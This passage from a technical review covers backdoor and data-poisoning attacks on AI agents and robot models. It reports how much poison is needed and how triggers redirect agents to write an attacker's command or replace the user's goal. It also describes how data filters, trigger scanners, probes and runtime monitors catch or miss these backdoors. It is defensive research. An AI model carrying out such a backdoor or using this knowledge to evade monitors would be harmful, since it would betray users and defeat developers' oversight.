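At 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, the poison that stated the behaviour as a fact amounted to about 500,000 short documents. Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller amounts, with one training run for each setting. In some of these runs, they trained the smaller models on proportionally less text. The table shows the percentage of requests with at least one hit in 32 tries, using the rare trigger after all of the clean training. A dash marks a combination they did not run.

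| Parameters and training tokens | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents | About 500,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, 15 billion tokens | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | – |
| 1.7 billion, 40 billion tokens | 0.0 | – | 20.8 | – |
| 4 billion, 100 billion tokens | – | 1.4 | 0.8 | 20.0 |

The smallest amount of poison with any effect on the 4-billion-parameter agent was 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the tokens. Across repeated tries, the agent wrote the attacker's command at least once for 1.4% of requests with the trigger and for none without it. The command appeared in 0.07% of individual outputs, or roughly 22 in 32,000, so the poisoning had a real effect but the backdoor was very weak. The comparison also starts from a high point, because the run with 500,000 documents was the most successful of the three main runs, which averaged 10.5%.

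With 50,000 poisoned documents, the attack was far more successful on the 1.7-billion-parameter agent than on the 4-billion-parameter one, an exception to the researchers' statement that success rises with size in every poisoning configuration. It was also more successful on that agent than on any of the three agents of the same size trained on ten times as many poisoned documents and two and a half times as much text overall. Differences between single runs or the smaller amount of clean text could explain this. Either way, these runs don't support a rule that a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough at any model size.

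The ordinary trigger never worked with 250 documents at any of the three model sizes, and with 2,500 it had no effect on the two smaller agents by the end of training. The experiments did not test the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger and 2,500 documents. The paper's abstract describes an attack that reaches roughly 92% at a poisoning rate of 0.1% and stays above zero at 0.0005%, but the first figure comes from the ordinary trigger and the second from the rare one.

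Document length partly explains the contrast with the 250 documents that were enough for gibberish. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. The 2,500 documents about the attacker's command were much shorter and contained about 500,000. With a similar amount of poisoned text, poisoning reliably produced gibberish before post-training, but the command was barely detectable after it. This suggests that the more specific behaviour needs more poisoned text, although the two studies measured success at different stages.

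It is unclear whether an attacker could supply enough poison. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to post about 12.6 million comments, on pages that accept them, to get 500,000 into a corpus. Even a comment on every suitable page would affect only 0.13% of documents, and since a comment is usually a small part of its page, the poison's share of tokens would be well below 0.1%. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues argued that a poisoning rate of 0.1% was realistic because an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to poison 0.27% of a corpus. They assumed that Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the training text, but it supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. An attacker could also publish their own pages, but none of these experiments measured how many of those would enter a corpus. The strong results are therefore best read as showing what happens if the poison gets in, while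 the results at 2,500 documents are closer to what one attacker might manage.

### A fixed command

The planted behaviour is a single command that hardly changes between runs. The agent doesn't have to work out how to harm the user, because the script on the attacker's server does that. In the tests, the agent also had only one turn to answer. By comparison, Zhan and colleagues' household agent needed about nine steps and had to adapt to the room as it went.

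An attacker may not need anything more elaborate, since a script with the user's permissions can copy files, install other software or delete the user's work. But the script then contains the attacker's plan, and the model has learned only to fetch it. Hu and colleagues leave open whether pretraining poison can teach a model to do more than reproduce a memorised string, such as choosing commands based on the state of the computer or, in a coding agent, adding subtle flaws tailored to each program it edits. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that pretraining poison can replace the user's goal with one that requires planning.

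*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that pretraining text about how AI systems behave affects how well aligned a model is, and that the effect lasts through post-training and further harmless fine-tuning. This is a general tendency that needs no trigger, unlike the command-line backdoor, which produces only one response when triggered. A test of goal replacement would need poison that describes a task without giving the exact actions, and an agent that has to work out the steps itself once the trigger appears.

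## Screening training data and scanning models for backdoors

Before deploying an agent, a developer can filter its training data or examine the trained model for signs of a backdoor. Filtering works only if poisoned examples look different from clean ones, which attackers try to prevent.

### Guardrail models as filters

Guardrail models are language models trained to flag harmful or manipulative text. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert and colleagues ran four of them over the poisoned traces for web and tool-using agents. The researchers had altered a step directly in some traces, while in others injected text had misled the teacher agent. Each cell below gives the percentage of poisoned samples the guardrail caught, then the percentage of clean samples it wrongly flagged.

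| Guardrail model | WebArena, altered directly | τ-Bench, altered directly | WebArena, misled teacher | τ-Bench, misled teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.9 |
| AprielGuard | 3.2 / 0.6 | 4.3 / 6.3 | 69.3 / 0.0 | 9.7 / 6.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5 / 9.3 | 7.8 / 51.8 | 6.6 / 6.0 | 20.8 / 50.3 |

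In 14 of the 16 tests, the guardrail caught less than 10% of the poison. The best result was AprielGuard's 69.3% on web pages that carried injected text. It caught only 3.2% of the web samples with a harmless-looking trigger, so it was probably recognising the injected instruction rather than the data leak that followed.

The best filter left 372 of the 1,242 poisoned web samples in the dataset. Boisvert and colleagues conclude that these would be more than enough to compromise an agent. They infer this from their earlier direct-poisoning experiment, which used a different trigger, rather than from training an agent on the filtered data. In that experiment, 225 poisoned samples were enough for some effect and 454 for a 99.1% success rate.

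GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged about half of the clean τ-Bench data because customers routinely give addresses and card numbers. In the misled-teacher test, it often flagged those messages in poisoned traces too but missed the tool output containing the injection, which the scoring counted as a miss. A developer who deleted every flagged trace would therefore remove more of the poisoned traces than the 20.8% in the table, but would also lose half of the clean data. If the filter deleted half of the poisoned traces as well, the poisoning rate would stay the same and about 100 of the test's 200 poisoned traces would remain. In the direct-poisoning experiment, 100 were enough for a 97.1% success rate.

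Having people review the flagged samples would not help much either. In a web dataset with 45,000 clean samples and 454 directly poisoned ones, AprielGuard's rates imply that it would flag about 280 clean samples and 14 poisoned ones. Reviewers would read about 20 clean samples for every poisoned one and would never see the other 440 poisoned samples.

### Why a single step looks harmless

A shop agent may have good reason to send a customer's details to an outside address, for instance to arrange a delivery. But doing so is wrong if the customer only asked whether their address was correct, so the action alone doesn't show that anything is wrong.

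A filter that judges each step separately computes some function $g(o_t, a_t)$ of the agent's observation and action. If the same observation and action occur in two traces, one where the user's goal calls for the action and one where it doesn't, $g$ has the same value for both. Making the filter larger or better trained doesn't change this. To distinguish the two cases, the filter would also need the instruction $\ell$ and the history $h_t$, as in $g(\ell, h_t, o_t, a_t)$. Boisvert and colleagues also conclude that defenses have to consider the whole interaction.

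The model that rated the web recordings against their goals still passed the 1,242 poisoned samples, because it judged each recording as a whole. A better filter would check whether the user's goal required each action. For GoBA's robot recordings, it would have to compare the instruction with the whole movement, since the arm moves competently throughout. Neither check would catch the translation dataset in which Yang and colleagues only raised the share of traces that used the attacker's tool, because every trace in it is legitimate.

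Harmful training data can also pass a monitor similar to those a leading AI company uses in production. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed this with data that made a small research model misaligned.

### Recovering a trigger from a language model

Filtering training data doesn't help someone who downloads a finished model and never sees that data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* presents a scanner for this situation, which needs the model's files but no examples of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues based it on the observation that backdoored language models tend to memorise the examples that gave them the backdoor.

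The scanner first prompts the model with only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model writes one, often by reproducing text from its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings for how the model chooses its words.

Next it looks for recurring fragments, using a method biologists apply to DNA. It groups outputs that share short runs of characters and keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of a group's outputs. It then joins overlapping runs into longer ones and takes the fragments from the largest group.

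In the third step, the scanner tests pieces of these fragments as possible triggers. It puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$ from a set $P$ and computes a score, where lower means more suspicious:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the weight of each term. The attention term $L_{\text{attn}}$ is low when the model processes the candidate almost separately from the rest of the prompt, a pattern that the researchers saw with real triggers. The entropy term $L_{\text{ent}}$ is low when the model's output becomes more predictable. The divergence term is low when the model's normal answer becomes unlikely:

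$$L_{\text{div}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

Here $b_1,\dots,b_S$ are the tokens the model writes without the candidate, $p_t$ gives their probabilities with the candidate, and $|V|$ is the model's vocabulary size.

Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates changes the model's behaviour. It prompts the model with 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, with and without each candidate. Normal answers have little in common. If a candidate changes the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner reports a backdoor. For backdoors that make a model write insecure code, it uses a program that finds security flaws, and reports a backdoor if a candidate more than doubles the share of insecure code.

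The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token of a five-token trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the original trigger could activate backdoors.

### What the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored language models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They made 45 themselves and downloaded two from Hugging Face. The backdoors followed those in the "sleeper agents" that the AI company Anthropic trained in 2024 to misbehave in response to a trigger. The trigger made 41 of the models repeat a hostile sentence and the other six write insecure code.

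| Model family | Backdoor | Models tested | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | Fixed sentence | 6 | 5 |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Fixed sentence | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed sentence | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed sentence | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed sentence | 3 | 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | Fixed sentence | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |

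The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-sentence backdoors, or 88%. In two of the misses, the trigger was not among the fragments the scanner selected. In the other three, its best candidate was part of the hostile sentence, which was the attacker's output rather than the trigger. A person reading the results would probably have suspected those three models.

The insecure-code results matter most for agents because the output varies. In four of the six insecure-code models, the scanner recovered most or all of the real trigger. In a fifth, its candidate was an unrelated piece of program code that happened to make the model's code less secure. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a fifth detection, but that is doubtful because the same text might steer even a clean model towards a riskier kind of program. Their published results for clean models cover only the similarity test, so they don't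 rule this out.

On that test, the scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, although one came close to the threshold. This is encouraging, but 13 models are too few to show that the false alarm rate is low enough for scanning a public hub. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still flag none of 13 about a quarter of the time. By July 2025, Hugging Face held more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of one Llama model alone, so that error rate would produce about 300 false alarms.

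The backdoors were also unusually easy to extract. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, and in the fixed-sentence models it came at the very start of the user's message, where the scanner's prompt ends. A model that reproduced its fine-tuning data evenly would therefore produce the trigger about half the time. In the researchers' own fixed-sentence models, it appeared in 54% to 95% of outputs on average, depending on the model family. The τ-Bench attack needed only 100 poisoned traces alongside about 4,000 clean ones, and its trigger was inside a tool result partway through a conversation, so the scanner's first step would probably produce such a trigger much less often.

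### Objects, meanings and ordinary words

The scanner can find triggers made of ordinary words, as long as the wording is fixed. The trigger in the insecure-code models was a plain statement of the year, and the scanner recovered it in most of them because it ranks candidates by their effect on the model rather than by how strange they look.

Triggers defined by meaning are harder to find because they have no fixed wording to recur. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise, that memorised text can be drawn out of a model, on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive writing about a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. The test did not cover the complete scanner, but the scanner's later steps can't find a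 trigger that never appears in the output. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes that earlier attacks have used triggers that aren't a single string, such as small pieces of text spread across a conversation.

The file-path trigger that Hu and colleagues planted during pretraining combines an ordinary company name with a general pattern. The name is a fixed string, so the scanner could in principle recover it. But the poison was in technical prose, and the scanner's prompt leads the model to reproduce chats from the fine-tuning data, which was clean in that experiment.

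When a backdoor's trigger is an object the agent sees, the scanner has no trigger string to recover. Microsoft says it has not explored how the scanner could work on models that process images as well as text. The scanner is even less suited to a robot model such as OpenVLA, which outputs movements and so can't write out a memorised instruction for the scanner to search. BEAT's household agents do write text, and a scanner might draw out fragments of the attacker's plan, such as moving a knife to a sofa. Those fragments could raise suspicion, but they wouldn't show that the sight of a knife starts the plan.

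The scanner's last step also has to provoke the harmful behaviour to recognise it. An agent that leaks customer records can't do so when the scanner only asks it for the capital of France, because it then has no records to leak and no tool for sending them. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that others could design tests for other behaviours. A test for agents would need a realistic task and working tools. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, argues more generally that testing a model in a chat window can't certify how it will behave in a different harness, because a trigger may depend on the available tools or on several turns of conversation. The coding backdoors that worked in Claude Code but never in Pi are an example.

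### Watching for what fine-tuning changed

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, avoid having to guess the trigger. They subtract a model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterwards and split the difference into separate directions:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each $u_i$ is a direction in which fine-tuning changed the output of one part of the network, and $\sigma_i$ is the size of that change. The method keeps the 20 directions with the largest $\sigma_i$ from each of two weight matrices in every layer. It then runs the model on harmless text and records how closely the network's internal activity lines up with each direction, which gives a normal range for each one. When the model is in use, the method flags any input that pushes this activity outside one of the ranges. A trigger should stand out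 because it activates something fine-tuning added that harmless text rarely activates.

Zhong and Raghunathan calibrated the method on large collections of ordinary chats and tested it on chat models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. Across nine set-ups, it flagged 93% to 100% of triggered cases and fewer than 1% of harmless inputs.

Boisvert and colleagues then tried it on their backdoored agents. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless tasks on τ-Bench and all of them on WebArena. Because it flagged nearly every harmless task too, its perfect detection rate is almost no evidence that it detected the backdoor itself.

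Boisvert and colleagues blame the calibration data. For τ-Bench, they used 1,000 samples from the clean data used to train the agent for airline tasks, but most of that data was general tool-use examples. The method therefore treated general tool use as normal, and real airline tasks looked abnormal. For WebArena, they used 10,000 traces that another project had collected on the same websites, but even these did not match the test tasks closely enough.

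The τ-Bench calibration may also have been too small. Suppose the calibration samples and a new harmless task come from the same source, making $n$ in all. The chance that the new task has the highest or lowest value in any one direction is at most $2/n$, so with $t$ directions the chance of a false alarm is at most about

$$\frac{2t}{n}.$$

With 40 directions in each of about 30 layers, $t$ is 1,200. If Boisvert and colleagues kept these settings, 10,000 samples would limit the false-alarm rate to 24%, but 1,000 would give a limit above 100%, which is no guarantee. The 100% false-alarm rate on WebArena therefore suggests mismatched data, while on τ-Bench mismatched data and too few samples may both have contributed. Better data is also hard to collect, because a developer who wants an agent to handle varied work can't list all of that work in advance.

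The method may also work less well on agents. In the chat models, the backdoor was a large part of what fine-tuning taught. An agent's fine-tuning also teaches it how to do its job, so some of the largest directions probably reflect ordinary skills that every real task uses.

Someone checking a published base model may also have no earlier version to subtract. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied their method to the weights alone, it detected every attack on some models and did little better than chance on others.

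*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for the trigger without running the model. On two small language models, its scan identified a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, but in none of the 16 cases where the attacker had prepared for the scan. This preparation did not always weaken the backdoor, which still worked every time in eight of those models. The scan identifies only a word or part of a word, so, like the Microsoft scanner, it cannot identify an object used as a trigger.

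### Probes that read a model's internal activity

A linear probe is a simple test for one direction in a network's internal activity. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic built probes that could predict whether one of its deliberately backdoored models was about to misbehave. Building them required no examples of the trigger or the misbehaviour.

The researchers wrote a question such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, followed by "yes" in one copy and "no" in another. They ran both copies through the model and recorded the activity $h$ at the last token, in a middle layer. The difference gives the probe's direction $d$, and a new prompt $x$ gets a score $s$:

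$$d = h_{\text{yes}} - h_{\text{no}}, \qquad s(x) = d \cdot h(x)$$

A high score predicts that the model will misbehave. The probe uses only the prompt, so it can flag a prompt before the model writes anything. One pair of sentences, about whether the model was a helpful AI, gave an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning a 99.3% chance that a random prompt that triggers the backdoor scores higher than a random prompt that doesn't. Similar questions also gave AUROCs above 99% across several models, triggers and kinds of misbehaviour.

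The control tests suggest that the questions mattered less than they seem to. Probes built from questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to danger reached up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. In a model without a backdoor, the probes could not separate the prompts. In the backdoored models, the difference between prompts that set off the backdoor and those that didn't was so large that many directions would pick it up. Anthropic warns that this may result from how its researchers inserted the backdoors. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, also suspect that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test.

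Zhong and Raghunathan tried similar probes on a model that someone else had backdoored by poisoning its reinforcement learning. They built one probe from the difference between a request for cheerful words and a request for curses, and another from the difference between usual and unusual things to say. Both probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but neither cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whereas a direction from their own analysis of the weights did. The test shows that a probe can detect harmful requests and still miss the backdoor. It doesn't show that Anthropic's probes would have failed, because those used different sentences.

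Backdoors that switch off a model's refusals suggest a plausible reason for this. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that adding the trigger to a harmful request makes the network's internal activity resemble its activity on a harmless one. A probe for danger could then give a triggered request a low score.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined the internal features of models with one billion and eight billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but these features did not necessarily control the switch. The researchers knew the triggers, so they could compare prompts with and without them, but a developer checking an unfamiliar model can't do this.

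*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* raises doubts about whether simple probes generalise to unintended deception. This matters less for backdoors because attackers plant them on purpose.

None of these tests involved an agent pursuing a replaced goal. A language model wouldn't associate a robot putting the wrong cup on a plate with danger, so a probe built from questions about danger might not detect it. Anthropic's control tests offer some hope, because the probes there seem to have detected the switch itself. The small grid agent of 2019 had a similar signal in the memory cells that moved to new values when the trigger appeared. Finding such cells in a large robot model would be harder for a developer who has never seen the trigger, and choosing an alarm threshold would again require harmless examples that match the agent's real work.

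## Detecting a redirected agent while it acts

A developer who finds nothing suspicious in the training data or weights can still monitor the agent while it acts. But a robot redirected by an attack such as GoBA moves normally while doing the wrong task, so a monitor that checks for odd movements may miss the attack.

The detector in *TMT* instead examines the model's internal activity. Several of GoBA's creators helped build it, and *TMT* tests it on GoBA and on two attacks that only disrupt the user's task, BadVLA and DropVLA.

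### Two signals learned from clean runs

A robot's control program queries the model at intervals. Each time, the model converts the camera images and the instruction into tokens (here, lists of numbers that represent pieces of the input), passes them through its layers and outputs the next movements. TMT computes two scores at every query.

The input score measures how unusual the tokens are. A small network learns the normal pattern from runs without a trigger, taking into account the average of the tokens from the previous query. The layer score measures whether the model's activity changes as expected from one layer to the next. For this, another network learns from the same runs to predict the activity in one layer from the activity in the layer before it. In simplified form, the scores at query $t$ are

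$$M_t = m(x_t, \bar x_{t-1}), \qquad L_t = d\big(h_t^{k+1},\, g(h_t^{k})\big).$$

Here $x_t$ stands for the tokens, $\bar x_{t-1}$ for the previous average, and $m$ for the learned measure of how unusual the tokens are. The activity in layer $k$ is $h_t^k$, the prediction is $g(h_t^k)$, and $d$ measures how far the prediction is from the truth.

Each score has its own threshold, calculated from further clean runs:

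$$\tau = Q_{0.99} + \lambda\cdot\text{MAD}$$

$Q_{0.99}$ is the value that 99% of the clean scores fall below. MAD, the median absolute deviation, measures how much the clean scores vary, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the safety margin. TMT raises an alarm if $M_t$ or $L_t$ exceeds its threshold, and one alarm at any query flags the whole run. The margin matters because some runs last more than 60 queries. With a 1% chance of a false alarm at each of 60 independent queries, 45% of clean runs would be flagged.

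Neither network needs an example of an attack, but the choice of which two layers to monitor depends on a suspicious run. After training, the robot keeps working on familiar tasks until a run has both an abnormal input score and abnormal layer errors. TMT then picks the pair of neighbouring layers with the largest excess error and monitors that pair from then on. A statistical test, not a person, confirms the incident, so a false alarm could lead to a poor choice of layers. All the results on unfamiliar tasks come after this step, so they apply to a robot that has probably already encountered its trigger.

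### Three attacks and ten other detectors

The main tests used backdoored OpenVLA-OFT models on LIBERO's suite of long tasks. The researchers trained TMT on clean runs of three tasks and tested it on other tasks. They compared it with five backdoor detectors and five methods designed to detect unusual behaviour or failures. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of triggered runs the detector caught, and the second is the percentage of clean runs it wrongly flagged.

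| Detector | What it examines | BadVLA | GoBA | DropVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMT | Inputs and layer-to-layer changes | 100 / 0.57 | 83.4 / 8.57 | 73.6 / 0 |
| TrustVLA | The model's uncertainty | 100 / 0.57 | 18.0 / 50.9 | 0.4 / 0.4 |
| STRIP | Effect of disturbing the image | 22.6 / 0 | 4.0 / 0 | 0.8 / 2.0 |
| TeCo | Effect of several kinds of image damage | 0.6 / 7.7 | 5.7 / 0.9 | 6.0 / 1.6 |
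| DeDe | Errors in reconstructing the input | 0.6 / 3.4 | 2.0 / 6.9 | 0 / 0 |
| DUP-MS | Statistics of internal activity | 0 / 0.3 | 4.9 / 0 | 1.6 / 2.0 |
| Deep SVDD | Distance from normal internal activity | 0 / 43.7 | 42.9 / 42.9 | 20.0 / 16.8 |
| RND | Novelty of the robot's state | 1.4 / 8.6 | 0.6 / 37.4 | 16.8 / 30.4 |
| ReDiffuser | Novelty | 100 / 4.0 | 15.1 / 0.3 | 22.8 / 0 |
| LogpZO | Fit of images and robot state to normal runs | 0 / 2.9 | 0.3 / 41.4 | 10.0 / 40.0 |
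| FIPER | Novelty | 0 / 1.7 | 5.1 / 1.1 | 26.0 / 0 |

Three detectors caught every BadVLA run, but only TMT caught more than half of the GoBA runs. Deep SVDD had the next-highest detection rate on GoBA, but it flagged the same share of clean runs as triggered ones, so its alarms didn't help identify attacks. The researchers describe the comparison as post hoc. They adapted the methods other than TMT themselves, several from image classifiers, and better adaptations might perform better.

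On unfamiliar tasks, the layer score alone caught 83.4% of GoBA runs, while the input score alone caught 0.6%. When the researchers trained TMT on clean runs of every task, the input score alone caught 95.4%, and the complete detector flagged only 0.6% of clean runs. A developer can therefore build a much better detector if they know all of a robot's tasks in advance.

GoBA, the only one of the three attacks that replaces the goal, also had the most false alarms. The percentages are consistent with 30 false alarms in 350 runs. The trigger can't have caused them, because clean runs don't contain it. But each attack produces a different backdoored model, and TMT learns its normal pattern, layers and thresholds separately for each one. With GoBA on two other models, π0.5 and the compact VLA-Adapter, TMT caught 87.7% and 83.3% of triggered runs and flagged 0% and 0.7% of clean ones. The high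 false-alarm rate may therefore come from one model rather than from goal replacement in general. TMT's miss rate was more consistent, at between 12% and 17% of redirected runs on all three models.

When TMT detected GoBA on OpenVLA-OFT, it raised the alarm an average of 0.28 queries after the trigger appeared, which is usually early enough to stop the arm before it picks anything up. On VLA-Adapter, the average delay was about ten queries.

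The real-robot test used π0.5 on a WidowX arm. In one demonstration, the user asks the arm to put a carrot in a pot, but an aubergine on the table triggers it to pick up a knife instead. The researchers trained TMT on two tasks and tested it on two others, with 30 runs per task. TMT and RND both detected every triggered run without flagging any clean ones, while TrustVLA detected no triggered runs. This was probably an easier problem than the main simulated test, where RND had caught almost no GoBA runs. STRIP and TeCo were left out because they query the robot model several times for each decision, which made them too slow.

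### One real alarm in a hundred

A false-alarm rate of 8.57% sounds tolerable until one considers how rare triggers are likely to be. Let $p$ be the share of runs with a trigger, $d$ the share of those that the detector catches and $f$ the share of clean runs that it flags. The chance that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}.$$

Suppose one run in 1,000 is triggered. Out of 100,000 runs, 100 contain the trigger, and TMT catches 83 of them at its GoBA rate. It also flags about 8,560 of the 99,900 clean runs. The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore

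$$\frac{0.001\times 0.8343}{0.001\times 0.8343 + 0.999\times 0.0857} \approx 0.0097,$$

or about one in 100. A robot that does 1,000 jobs a day would stop for roughly 86 false alarms and less than one real one, and its operators would soon learn to ignore them.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08%, or one clean run in 1,200. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector's rate is that low would take about 3,600 clean runs without an alarm, ten times as many as in the main GoBA test. The perfect score on π0.5 included no false alarms in about 300 clean runs, which is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, only one alarm in 12 would be real.

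The calculation treats runs as independent, but an object left on a table would trigger the robot repeatedly. Several alarms in one place would therefore be better evidence of an attack than one. The advantage is smaller if false alarms also cluster, for instance on a task absent from the detector's training data.

A detector that ranks cases well can still miss attacks or give too many warnings if its threshold is poorly set. STRIP gave a random GoBA run a more suspicious score than a random clean run 94% of the time, but its threshold was so strict that it caught only 4%. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) reports the opposite problem with a probe that predicts ordinary robot failures. Partly blocking OpenVLA's view cut its success from 57 runs in 100 to 17, and the probe then ranked the moments just before a failure above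 other moments 97.2% of the time. However, with a threshold set at the 95th percentile of clean scores, it averaged 3.32 warnings per run when the view was clear.

### Finding the trigger in the picture

TrustVLA, from Fu and colleagues, is designed to raise an alarm and also to find the trigger in the camera image and paint over it, so that the robot can carry on with the user's task.

It starts from the model's uncertainty about each small patch of the image, measured at every layer. Let $V$ be the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary and $E$ the total evidence that the model's activity at that patch gives for all of them. The uncertainty is

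$$u = \frac{V}{E + 2V},$$

which falls as the evidence grows. In models backdoored with BadVLA and INFUSE, the trigger made the uncertainty low and nearly equal across the picture in late layers, whereas on a normal image it varies from one object to another. It also made the first layer unusually uneven. TrustVLA adds up measures of these changes and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold set on clean runs.

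TrustVLA starts its search for the trigger with patches that receive more attention in the late layers than in the network as a whole. It covers a small group of them, at most 16 of 256, and recalculates the score. If the score returns to normal, TrustVLA fills in the covered area from its surroundings and passes the repaired image to the robot. If covering any such group fails to restore the score, TrustVLA reports a problem instead of attempting a repair.

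In Fu and colleagues' tests on LIBERO, TrustVLA detected 1,989 of 2,000 runs triggered by BadVLA and all 2,000 triggered by INFUSE, with no false alarms in 4,000 clean runs. The triggered robots completed none of the user's tasks before TrustVLA's repair and 84.0% to 97.6% after it, depending on the suite. On a physical arm, the trigger reduced success to one run in 30 on each of two tasks. TrustVLA raised this to 15 and 24, compared with 17 and 28 for the same backdoored model without the trigger. Setting the detection threshold requires enough clean data; in a smaller test, false alarms fell from 17.2% with five clean samples to 2.5% with 40.

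These figures are far better than TrustVLA's 18% on GoBA in the later comparison. TrustVLA caught only 18.6% of GoBA runs even after calibration on every task, so unfamiliar tasks can't explain the gap. A more likely reason is that BadVLA scrambles the model's internal features, while a model triggered by GoBA carries out a task it has learned. On the unfamiliar tasks, TrustVLA usually scored the redirected runs as more normal than the clean ones.

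A method from February 2026, by a partly overlapping team, also repairs the image. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Betrays*, call it Bera. It records the average features $\mu$ of image patches in successful clean runs and their usual variation $\Sigma$, then measures how far each new patch $b_j$ is from that norm:

$$s_j = (b_j-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (b_j-\mu)$$

Bera erases a patch only if $s_j$ is abnormally high and the deeper layers' attention to the patch is unusual. A separate network then rebuilds the missing area from the rest of the image.

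The researchers trained robots to make dangerous movements, such as hitting the table, when a trigger was in view. On OpenVLA, Bera reduced the attack's success rate from 90–97% to 3–7% across four tasks, while causing at most one additional failure in 30 clean runs. Stopping the attack didn't always restore the user's task. With Bera on another model, DexGraspVLA, the robot made the attacker's movement in 3% to 13% of triggered runs, but it carried out the user's task in only 74% on average.

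Bera was less effective when the trigger was a bottle cap that suited the scene than when it was a checkerboard. This suggests it may also be weak against goal replacement, where the trigger can be an ordinary object among others on a table. Erasing such an object from the robot's view could also lead the robot to knock it over. Li and colleagues did not test an attack that gives the robot a whole new task.

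Results also depend on which detector one picks. Syeda and Elmahallawy found that backdoors with conditional triggers escaped some detectors but not others.

### Comparing a software agent's reasons with its actions

Unlike a robot arm, many software agents write out their thoughts before acting, and a monitor can check these thoughts. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses them in a defense called ReAgent, which makes two comparisons.

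At each step, ReAgent asks whether the action $A_i$ fits the thought $T_i$ that came before it. When the task is finished, it gives the agent's model the whole series of thoughts and asks what instruction would explain them. It then compares this reconstructed instruction $I'$ with the user's real one, $I$:

$$A_i \overset{?}{\sim} T_i \ \text{ at every step}, \qquad I' \overset{?}{\sim} I \ \text{ at the end}$$

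An attacker who avoids one check tends to be caught by the other. Suppose a user asks a database agent to change a record, and the backdoored agent also deletes some rows. If the agent mentions only the change in its reasoning, the deletion is inconsistent with that reasoning. If it mentions the deletion too, the instruction reconstructed from that reasoning will include a deletion the user never requested.

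The team tested ReAgent on three jobs with three language models, each backdoored using training data that was half poisoned. For each model and job, they tried one backdoor that appeared only in the agent's actions and one that also appeared in its reasoning. The table gives the range across these six cases.

| Job | Attacks missed | Clean tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer | 24–47% | 3–6% |
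| Managing a database | 2–33% | 5–10% |
| Shopping online | 10–48% | 12–24% |

With the stronger GPT-4o, ReAgent missed 12% of attacks on the computer-operating job and flagged 6% of clean tasks. Other defenses did much worse. Rewording the user's request, for instance, let through at least 84% of the database and shopping attacks. But like TMT, ReAgent would raise mostly false alarms if triggers were rare. Its best result was on the database job, where it caught 98% of attacks but also flagged 10% of clean tasks. At those rates, if one task in 1,000 were triggered, about one alarm in 100 would be real.

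Many false alarms came from harmless differences in wording. For example, a user's price limit of 40 dollars might appear in the reconstruction only as a requirement that the item be within the user's price range. Asking the model to explain each verdict reduced false alarms from 38% to 6% in one test.

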